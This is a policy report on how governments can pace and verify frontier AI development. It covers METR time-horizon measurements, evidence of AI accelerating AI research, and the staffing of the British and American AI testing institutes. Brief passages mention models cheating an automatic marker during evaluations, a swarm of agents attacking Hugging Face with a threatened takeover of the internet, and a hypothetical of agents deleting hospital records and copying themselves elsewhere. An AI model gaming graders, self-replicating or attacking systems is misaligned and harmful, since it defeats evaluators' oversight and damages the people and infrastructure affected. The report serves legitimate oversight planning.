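Scher and colleagues argue that governments should not wait for clearer evidence of danger, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities. They say governments should set limits well short of the likely danger. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains one. Chips also spread more widely during a delay, which makes them harder to track.

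They concede that their plan would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### A speed limit

Amodei rejects a halt as "infeasible and undesirable" but now favours slowing down. In September 2026, he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack suggested a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6–12 months, causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

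Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how stronger ones might go wrong. He thinks current models are worth studying, so an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) explains that the company could use the model for safety and security work in the meantime. The other principles cover risk assessments, evaluators with employee-like access to the companies, limits on models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities, and testers with the legal power, which the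 British and American units lack, to block both releases and internal training.

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds this nowhere near enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who he thinks should stop. He had taken the September plan as an offer to slow to 50 km/h, but now sees it as an offer to slow to 85.

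Häggström supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Anthropic's models would come between the start of runaway self-improvement and extremely powerful AI. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei says would make a large difference. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because a company's older models could continue doing research during each wait. By Amodei's own reasoning, then, 84 days is too short to offer much protection, and Anthropic's 14-day wait serves mainly as a demonstration.

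### Who would check?

Each of these proposals would need people who can measure AI or verify what its developers are doing.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | What somebody would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nothing yet | How fast automated research is moving, and how to slow it |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Superintelligence, and advanced AI until there are rules | Whether a model matches people at many tasks or could overthrow a government |
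| Draft treaty | Large training runs and some research | Where the chips are and what they are doing |
| Speed limit | Early use of a new model to improve the next | Whether the model is much more capable, and what staff use it for |

Enforcing a waiting period would involve a lot of checking. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a company should send an outside auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the model's exact weights. The waiting period would start when the auditor received the hash. An inspector could later check that the model in use had the same hash as one that had completed the wait. Someone would still have to judge which models were capable enough to be covered, and the company would often want a different decision.

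International limits are harder to check. IFP describes several possible methods. A meter could track a data centre's power use to show what kind of work its chips were doing, or inspectors could rerun a small sample of its computations. A trusted AI system might read a rival's secret records, report only whether the rival had kept the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. But none of these methods is mature, and by IFP's estimate barely 50 people work on them. Without them, IFP warns, countries could enforce a limit only by intrusive means such as mass inspections or closing data centres, and an effort to pace AI development might become a pause.

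Some restrictions don't have to wait for better science. IFP thinks the United States could probably enforce limits on its own companies today by threatening legal action. Scher and colleagues chose to limit computing power partly because chips are expensive, specialised and easier to count than a model's abilities are to measure. Enforcing their treaty would depend more on chip inspectors and intelligence officers than on chemists who test chatbots, so a government with an excellent testing laboratory could still be unready to enforce it.

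The disagreement, then, is mostly about what scientific capacity is for. IFP would let companies continue until evidence showed that some kind of automated research posed severe risks, and then encourage them to move staff and computers to safety work or useful products. Scher and colleagues would stop companies until evidence showed that they could continue safely. Both would need scientists who could judge that evidence, but they disagree about what should happen while it is inconclusive, which may be most of the time.

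The complaint about slowness also applies to the critics' own remedies. Negotiating a treaty between rival powers would probably take longer than building a testing unit, and Scher and colleagues admit that progress in AI could undermine their plan if governments delay.

### Handing the lead to rivals

The usual reply is that whoever slows down alone hands the lead to somebody less careful. Axios says the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies might both prefer a slower race, but each does better by speeding up no matter what the other does, so both speed up. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa sees "zero chance" of a slowdown because Elon Musk would never agree to one.

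Musk, Altman and others endorsed Amodei's September plan within hours, according to Parekh, but endorsing a plan doesn't commit anyone to following it. A New York Assembly member complains in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. Outlook Business quotes David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, who mocked Anthropic for warning about disaster and then racing ahead.

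The main sponsors of three state AI safety laws issued a joint statement calling on the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). Companies may be unable to do this alone because competition law restricts what rivals can agree on, which is why Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support. A law that bound every American company would largely solve the dilemma between them.

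Such a law would not bind China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. One wait of 60 to 90 days would fit within that lead, but six might use it up.

In response, Amodei proposes to slow China too, through tighter chip export controls, and to seek cooperation on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Leicht adds that the objection is losing political force, and expects that both Congress and the White House could soon be willing to restrain AI with or without a deal with China.

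Scher and colleagues give a more radical answer, that nobody wins a race to build AI that its makers cannot control. If they are right about the danger, China has its own reasons to stop. But the Chinese government would have to believe them, and in 2025 they judged that neither it nor the US government was worried enough. Each government would also suspect the other of hiding chips.

The United States faced similar distrust over nuclear tests. Its defence research agency, now called DARPA, ran a programme called Project Vela to check whether the Soviet Union was complying with the 1963 treaty that banned most such tests. IFP wants DARPA to run an equivalent programme for AI chips.

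## How fast AI is advancing and how much warning governments will get

Much of the disagreement between these camps is about how much time governments will have. If AI's abilities grow slowly, a government can hire scientists, study the evidence and legislate at its usual speed, but if they grow quickly, it may still be hiring when the danger arrives. The best-known measure of how fast these abilities are growing comes from METR, a non-profit. Amodei cited METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack when he changed his mind.

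### How METR measures a time horizon

In March 2025 METR's researchers proposed describing each AI model by its time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same task six times, with tools for writing and running code. Staff check for runs in which the model cheated, for instance by tricking the automatic marker. Finally they fit a curve to the results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

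p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An imaginary model with a four-hour horizon and k equal to 1 has an 80% chance of success at a one-hour task, 50% at a four-hour task and 20% at a sixteen-hour task. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which an employer who needs reliable work would care more about. This model's 80% horizon would be one hour.

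A time horizon measures how hard a task an AI model can manage. People often mistake it for how long the model can work alone, but models usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. Succeeding "half the time" also doesn't mean that a model has even odds on every task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

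### The results of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour, and the long-run trend was one doubling every six or seven months.

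AI capabilities are getting harder to measure because existing tests are too easy for the newest models. METR (2026) noted in February that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. Once a model passes nearly all of them, METR cannot use them to tell whether it is good or exceptional. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

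Longer tasks help, but timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of their work before anybody tested a model. The tasks also go out of date, because at the November rate a 32-hour task becomes as easy for models as a 16-hour task was less than four months earlier.

Tasks that a computer can mark pose another problem, because companies can train models on very similar ones. METR therefore added some tasks that require judgement. In one, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found progress on hard-to-score tasks, but it is difficult to say how much.

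METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimate of any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), repeated METR's analysis with more allowance for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, and only METR has the data to check this.

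### The arithmetic of delay

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 2^(d/3.6) during a government delay of d months. The table compares this with growth at the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

| Delay | What might take that long | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Reviewing a model before release | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
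| 1 year | Hiring specialist staff | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | Enlarging the American testing unit | 32 times | 6 times |
| 2 years | Building a new institution | 100 times | 11 times |

By the time a scientist whose appointment takes a year starts work, models would therefore be able to complete tasks ten times as long as when the post was advertised. Speeding up the slowest work matters most. Cutting recruitment from a year to three months reduces the growth in task length during the wait from 10 times to 1.8 times, while cutting a review from 30 days to 14 makes almost no difference.

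Small errors in the rate also matter more over long periods. If the true doubling time is within 10% of 3.6 months, growth is 8 to 13 times over one year and 67 to 170 times over two. A minister can plan next year's budget around growth of about ten times, but a figure for 2029 would be little better than a guess.

If the November rate continued, the best models' time horizon would grow from 27 hours to 167 hours, a working month, by about September 2027. METR's original trend pointed to 2030. But METR (2026), in a note on the method's limits, calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". Most month-long jobs involve working with other people, which METR's tasks do not.

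The two years it takes to build a team are some reason to think preparation is too slow, but not that it is useless. Models will advance during that time whether or not the government builds a team. A government that has built one by then can examine the next model within weeks, instead of still needing two years to get ready.

### What a time horizon does not measure

How dangerous a model is depends partly on what it is used for, who can use it, whether its safeguards hold, and how well hospitals and power companies defend themselves. A model with a 27-hour time horizon is therefore not 27 times as dangerous as one with a one-hour horizon. A chatbot can give a dangerous answer about anthrax in a minute, while tidying a hospital's database is harmless work that might take a skilled person a week.

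METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Using the same method, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

Even in software, a tenfold rise in the length of tasks AI can complete does not always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that, unlike a thermometer, no measure of AI ability has equal steps. If so, "ten times" in the table describes the length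 of tasks, and nobody can use it to calculate how much better the models are.

A more damaging criticism is that the tests are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark trends with data from OpenAI and Google on their own employees' use of AI. By Naam's reconstruction, the benchmark trends implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. On real work, the horizon was about 12 minutes at OpenAI, 133 times shorter, and about 9 minutes at Google. The gap was also growing.

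Naam inferred the 26.7-hour figure, which METR never measured, from a different index of AI ability. Naam also had little comparable data from Anthropic, which may be further ahead. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. The research organisation Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that lead its own index, real tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

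These findings fit the slow economic effects of AI so far. They are less reassuring for hacking, which resembles METR's tasks more than office work does. A break-in either succeeds or fails, and an intruder who fails can try again with few consequences. A government could therefore reasonably base its cyber-defence plans on the fast trend and its plans for job losses on a slower one.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

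Automated AI research could shorten the doubling time further. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, Institute for Progress, August 2026) reviews the evidence for the employees' letter. It divides the skills needed for AI research into software engineering (writing the code for experiments) and "research taste" (choosing which experiments are worth running).

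They found good support for progress in software engineering. Besides the time horizons, they cite a long-running Anthropic experiment in which models now speed up AI training clearly more than people do in the same time. The evidence on research taste is weaker. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. But there were only two human researchers, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

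Fist and colleagues could not establish whether this work was making AI as a whole advance faster. Anthropic's figures suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent figures showed no recent speed-up as of August. Full automation might only sustain the current rate of progress, because limited computing power would still constrain experiments and each new improvement might be harder to find. Models might also keep improving at mathematics and code without getting much better at messier work. In the most worrying scenario Fist and colleagues consider, advances as large as Claude Mythos would arrive every week or even every day, so a 30-day review would be out of date before it ended.

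In November, METR published an assessment based on unusually deep access to Anthropic's internal data. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR found that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it going further.

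This is stronger evidence than Fist and colleagues had, but outsiders cannot check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The finding also concerns only one company, and the same month's data from OpenAI and Google led Naam to a much less dramatic view.

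In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderately more likely that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

Davidson describes a loop in which better models do more research work, that work produces more research, and the research produces better models. Recent progress suggests that the first link is stronger than Davidson had thought. The second link could still weaken, because even a thousand AI researchers would achieve little if they had to wait for the same computers. A twofold speed-up without a serious shortage of computing power rules out the most pessimistic versions of this argument, but a shortage could still appear later.

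The first conclusion is reason enough for a government to track automated research closely. The second would justify emergency powers, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

### The record of forecasts

Ministers who cannot judge the evidence on AI progress themselves may turn to forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and things they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

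| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
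| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | OpenAI published its AI's solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so many forecasts, including Todd's, fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread low scores. On many tests, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be close to rapid improvement.

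Four of the five questions in the table concern tests or mathematics, where AI has advanced fastest. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's own forecasts were also among those Todd assessed, though the result was unflattering.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, Cotra thought this was much too low, but METR's November figure was 27 hours, well within the original range. The comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks, but one startling result in spring was a poor reason to discard the forecast.

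### Why some experts still expect a long wait

Despite fast progress on tests, not everyone expects AI to do everything soon. Kapoor and Narayanan, for instance, expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. To see how such a distant date can fit with the record above, suppose a survey asks forecasters when AI will outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century, and the median answer is 2050.

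Forecasters who underestimate next year's test scores can still have good reasons for such an answer, because this milestone requires AI to excel at everything. AI that surpassed the best programmers, accountants and translators but not the best judges or child psychologists would not meet it, so the date depends on whichever occupation takes AI the longest to master.

If AI's time horizon in some kind of work is 100 times shorter than in software, it would reach today's software horizon in about two years at the November rate of improvement, or about four years at the older rate. A large gap today therefore does not by itself add decades. Forecasters who give a date of 2050 must expect progress to be much slower in some occupations, or to stall. That is possible, since nobody can automatically grade a judge's sentencing or a manager's handling of a quarrel. But forecasters' recent record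 is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late.

The phrase "assuming that this happens in the current century" also affects what a median forecast means. If a forecaster sees a 20% chance that it won't happen before 2100, a median of 2050 means a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of the remaining 80%. The same forecaster might also see a 10% chance by 2032, but we can't tell that from the median.

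The chance that the milestone arrives early matters most to a government that needs time to prepare. If a government needed three years to set up a retraining scheme and wanted it ready by the median forecast date of 2050, it would start in 2047. According to that forecast, the scheme would be too late in half of the cases where the milestone arrived this century. The government would do better to choose a date before which the milestone has only a small chance of arriving, and start three years earlier.

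Governments should therefore use the two kinds of forecast for different preparations. The forecasts that proved too slow were about particular abilities, and one ability, such as finding flaws in banking software, can be enough to cause a crisis. Governments should start work on cyber-defence, testing teams and emergency plans now, assuming that the next forecast will also be too slow. Distant dates such as 2050 are forecasts of when AI will replace nearly all office work. They are a fair reason not to rebuild the tax and benefits system this year, but governments should not put off collecting the figures that would show when to start.

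### Who would see it coming

Governments can get much more warning about a trend than about a particular model. American officials had more than a year's notice that AI was approaching the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, but still had to improvise when the model appeared. Several indicators could help governments anticipate both trends and individual models, and organisations outside government collect most of them.

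Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, which makes sudden jumps easier to spot but can conceal uneven abilities. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that in autumn 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on the index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A government worried about hacking would want the separate scores. Epoch AI has also cautioned that the acceleration it found on three measures was mostly in programming and mathematics, and may not extend to other areas.

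A newer approach tests people and AI together. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a piece of AI training code run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with one task, but a government laboratory could repeat it with each new model to see whether the gains are growing.

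| Indicator | Possible warning sign | Who collects it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | Doubling in much less than 3.6 months | METR | Mostly software tasks |
| Index of many tests | A jump above the trend | Epoch AI | One total hides uneven abilities |
| Performance on real work | Results catching up with test scores | OpenAI, Google, Epoch AI | Companies choose what to publish |
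| Speed-up of human researchers | Larger gains with each new model | METR | Only a pilot so far |
| Progress inside companies | Unreleased models improving faster than public ones | Companies, and METR by agreement | Companies can withhold the evidence |

Progress inside the companies would probably give the earliest warning of automated AI research, since they use their best models before anyone else can. When unreleased models are included, METR's figures for Anthropic contradict the argument that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed. Mowshowitz writes that one could make that argument from the public models alone.

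Fist and colleagues want AI companies to publish how far they have automated their research, and want Congress to require transparency about how the companies manage the risks. Naam, who doubts that superintelligence is near, also wants Anthropic to publish more. People who expect AI to advance at very different speeds can agree on this because the same data could prove either side wrong.

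## Whether governments can recruit, fund and keep scientific staff

A government that relies on outside organisations for most of these indicators still needs its own scientists to interpret them. People who can do that usually earn far more at an AI company than in public service. Britain and the United States have both tried to hire them, with very different results.

### How Britain built a staff of 200

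The AI Security Institute (AISI) has about 200 staff, according to *Director AISI*, its job advert for one of its two leaders. More than 100 are technical staff, and the rest work on policy, national security and operations. The advert describes the technical team as the largest government team working on AI safety and security.

The institute's budget is about £60 million a year, based on an Associated Press story on ABC News that puts CAISSI's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute ($161 million in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The effect depends on how many years the money has to last. Over three years, it would raise the annual budget by about two-thirds. The Treasury also promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs, which testing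 models for dangerous abilities cannot show.

Most of AISI's recent offers to technical staff have been between £65,000 and £145,000. The institute splits this into a base salary and a "technical talent allowance", which its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* describes as ordinary pay under a civil service name. In one older advert, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, the base salary was £35,720 of a package of at least £65,000. The split lets the government pay more for a rare skill without raising the salary of everyone on the same grade. It also saves money on pensions, because the employer contributes 28.97% of the base salary and nothing on the allowance. The contribution for the job in the advert would be about £10,300, compared with £18,800 if the whole £65,000 were base salary.

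AISI also had to hire faster than the civil service normally does. Leading AI researchers expect to go from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission enforces the rule that civil service jobs go to the best candidate in an open competition, but the law allows exceptions. In 2024 it began piloting "class approvals" for AISI, which let the institute hire a small number of people for agreed types of role without asking permission for each person, provided that each passed several technical and behavioural interviews. After monitoring the results, the commission raised the limit on hires, and it has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

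Skipping open competition makes favouritism easier, which is why the commission publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts. The exceptions also last for a fixed period, so this route brings people in quickly but does not by itself keep them.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI has attracted top technical people despite paying less than companies. Part of the attraction is that staff can use several frontier models before their release, publish research and work without pressure to build a product. The institute advertises "ample compute", and in 2023 the government promised it priority access to new national supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol.

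Security vetting limits what some recruits can do. AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality, but clearance for secret work usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from San Francisco to London could start testing a chatbot's safeguards soon after arriving, but might have to wait years to see intelligence on which attackers matter most.

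The evidence that the AI Security Institute (AISI) can keep its leaders is weaker. Its careers page quotes Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal as its former chief scientist and former research director, and it has invited expressions of interest in the research director's post. In September 2026 Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time roles for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says she would stay on as vice-chair and take a part-time post at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

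These departures do not seem to have stopped the AI Security Institute's work. Two people lead it jointly, one responsible for science and the other for policy, national security and operations, so it does not depend entirely on either. By late November, its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who sent the institute's warning to Burnham.

### America's smaller and less stable centre

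CAISI has much less money. It gets $10 million a year and had a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, so IFP put its working budget for 2026 at $15 million. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so $10 million would pay for about 28 people, with nothing left for computers.

IFP estimates that a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year, and that one able to do everything in President Trump's AI Action Plan would need up to $84 million. Trump requested $27 million in his 2027 budget, close to the estimate for the minimal version. Officials prepared that request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview.

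Even $84 million may be too low. IFP allows one member of support staff for every six to ten technical staff and says this matches AISI, but only a little over half of AISI's 200 staff are technical. Some of the others do policy work that IFP budgets for separately, so the gap is smaller than it looks. IFP also assumes that a test can run for many years without a major update, but METR's tests became too easy for the best models much sooner.

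The United States would have to spend roughly $320 million a year to match Britain's spending on AISI as a share of the total government budget. Britain spends $80 million on AISI, and the federal government spends about four times as much overall as the British government. IFP's estimate of $850 million a year is therefore too high.

City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026) argues that the centre has the right focus but too little capacity. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, publishes the magazine, so hostility from the right does not fully explain the lack of money.

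The centre has also lost two directors in 2026. The government hired one in April and fired that person within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of its parent agency, NIST, now runs the centre as well. If hiring a scientist takes more than three months, a director who stays only that long will leave before their recruits arrive. Senior researchers also have little reason to leave a secure job when they don't know who will be in charge.

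| | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About £60 million ($80 million) | $10 million, plus a temporary loan |
| New money | £120 million announced in October 2026 | $27 million requested for 2027 |
| Staff | About 200, over half technical | $10 million would pay for about 28 |
| Usual pay | £65,000–145,000 for most technical offers | At most $195,200 on the main federal scale |
| Leadership in late 2026 | Two joint leaders | Acting director who also runs NIST |
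| Test reports | Still publishing | Publication halted |

### Independence and the White House

In 2026 CAISSI stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Some results should stay secret, since a detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards would help criminals, but a published summary could leave out the method. Without any report, a hospital choosing between two models has only the companies' descriptions, and other scientists cannot check whether the centre's tests were sound.

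That autumn, the centre's officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press (AP) learned of the request from two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that political staff could alter or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry. Suppose testers found a serious flaw in a model the week before its maker and the president were due to announce a large investment together. An official who wanted to avoid trouble could ask the centre to repeat the test, and the announcement would go ahead in the meantime. Nobody outside would know, because the centre no longer publishes. Its staff would also remember how quickly the government fired the director in April. An informal arrangement makes such interference easier, since there may be no written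 rule about who can change or delay a result.

Others think that working closely with the White House could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument is serious because the White House set up the task force that responded to the release of Claude Mythos Preview, and scientists who wanted to influence the response needed to take part in its discussions. A unit that reports only through NIST and the Commerce Department might deliver an excellent analysis too late to influence the decision.

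British experience suggests that a scientific institute can be close to the head of government and still publish its work. Until September, Leung advised the prime minister while helping to run AISI, and the institute kept publishing. AISI also lacks legal independence, since it is part of a government department. Closeness to the president is therefore less worrying than the combination of private findings, informal instructions and a director who can be dismissed at will. Publishing summaries on a fixed timetable would remove much of the danger without reducing the centre's access to the White House. The promised benefit has yet to appear, as the centre's budget was still $10 million a year in November.

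### Pay caps, shares and clearances

American agencies face obstacles to hiring AI experts that more money for the centre would not remove. Mahmood (2026) describes them in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. The main federal pay scale stops at $195,200. Bonuses can raise total pay to $250,600, the top of the scale for senior appointees, but the median software engineer at AI companies earns more than $500,000.

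Pay caps probably matter less than this gap suggests. At the October exchange rate, £145,000 is about $195,000, so most of AISI's offers are within the American limit. London's AI companies also pay much more than the government, although salaries in London are generally lower than in San Francisco. If AISI can recruit at those rates, the Americans' difficulty must have other causes too.

Conflict-of-interest rules can make it harder to recruit engineers from AI companies. Officials generally cannot work on matters that affect companies in which they own shares, so an engineer who joins from an AI company may have to sell most of theirs. For many engineers, the shares are worth more than several years' salary. Shares in a private company may also be hard to sell quickly, and someone who sells early misses any later rise in price. Two years in government could therefore cost an engineer millions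 of dollars, far more than the difference in pay.

Ordinary federal hiring is also slow. Its rules set out how agencies must rank and interview candidates, to prevent favouritism. Agencies can already use direct-hire authority to skip most of these rules for technical AI jobs until 2028. Mahmood concludes that attracting good candidates is now harder than selecting them.

A recruit who will see secret information then needs a security clearance. Investigators check matters such as debts and foreign contacts, which can take months. The requirement also excludes many good candidates, because clearances are generally open only to US citizens and many of the country's AI researchers come from abroad.

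Mahmood proposes several remedies, some of which need no new law.

| Remedy | What it would do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US Tech Force | Place groups of 1,000 technical fellows in agencies for one or two years | Fellows leave soon after learning how an agency works |
| Tech Force Reserve | Let experts work for the government up to 130 days a year and keep their company jobs | Their employers may have an interest in the work |
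| "Highly Qualified AI Experts" | Let an agency hire up to 20 experts outside the usual hiring and pay rules | Congress would have to create it |
| Critical position pay | Let agencies pay above $250,600 for certain AI roles | The federal personnel office must approve it |
| Staff exchanges | Borrow experts from universities and non-profits and share the cost | The main programme does not cover companies |

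The Tech Force, which the government announced in December 2025, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, or about 35 for each of 1,000 places. This is an encouraging sign that many technologists would consider government work. But expressing interest takes little effort, and most government technology jobs do not require the rare skill of assessing what frontier models can do.

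The special authority for 20 experts looks more useful for testing. Twenty experts would be few for a department, but they would expand a team of 28 to 48. Mahmood models the authority on an existing Pentagon programme, so Congress would not have to invent the rules.

Short terms also have an advantage in this field, because new arrivals from AI companies know how those companies currently train and test models, while a researcher who left three years ago worked on models that are no longer advanced. But new arrivals do not know which agency can act on a warning, or why the last team abandoned a particular test. A laboratory therefore needs some staff who stay for many years and others who serve short terms.

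### From alert to first day of work

No government can permanently employ an expert on every kind of AI emergency. An alternative is surge capacity, which means arrangements to bring in outside experts within days. In November 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* described seven AI crises that could plausibly happen within two to five years, including a cyber-attack on critical infrastructure and a defence system failure that accidentally escalates a conflict. The US federal government has some capable teams for such crises, but they are often small and overworked. Most of the relevant experts work in companies, universities, non-profits and government-funded research centres.

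The institute mainly proposes a National AI Reserve Corps of experts who already have security clearances. It also wants agencies to list the AI security skills of their existing staff, sign contracts in advance that they can activate immediately, and train their own recruiters.

Suppose a group of hospitals reports that AI agents are deleting appointments from its computers. The national cyber agency can see the deletions but cannot tell which model the agents run on, or whether they have left copies of themselves elsewhere. It needs somebody who can use the records an AI agent leaves to work out what it did.

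| Stage | Ordinary hiring | With a reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the missing skill | Managers ask around for days | A staff inventory shows on Monday morning that nobody has it |
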